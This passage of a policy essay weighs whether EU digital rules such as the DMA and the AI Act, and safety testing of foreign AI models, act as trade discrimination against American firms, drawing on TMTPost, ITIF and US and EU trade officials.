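Supporters see such conditions as ordinary consumer protection. A country that tests imported medicines and inspects foreign airlines isn't usually accused of attacking trade, and a model that can help someone hack a bank is just as dangerous if it was trained abroad. TMTPost's *U.S. Threatens to Use 'Every Tool' Against EU Digital Tax* reports that Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade chief, offered a version of this defence when he described European digital rules as "democratically adopted".

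Critics answer that a rule can be neutral in its wording and still fall mainly on foreigners. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, makes this argument against the DMA. Most of the companies the EU has subjected to the DMA's special duties are American. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, complained in July that the EU's fines on Google totalled more than 2% of the EU's budget.

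The charge is weaker against the AI Act. Its computing thresholds also cover mostly foreign labs, but only because most frontier labs are foreign. Mistral has the same duties as OpenAI. If the Commission fined American labs and overlooked similar failings at Mistral, the critics would have a much better case.

If an American SRO tested Mistral's models under rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had helped to write, the EU could make almost the same argument as ITIF. A law in force since December 2023 also lets the EU restrict foreign services in response to economic coercion, and American labs earn far more in Europe than Mistral does in the United States.
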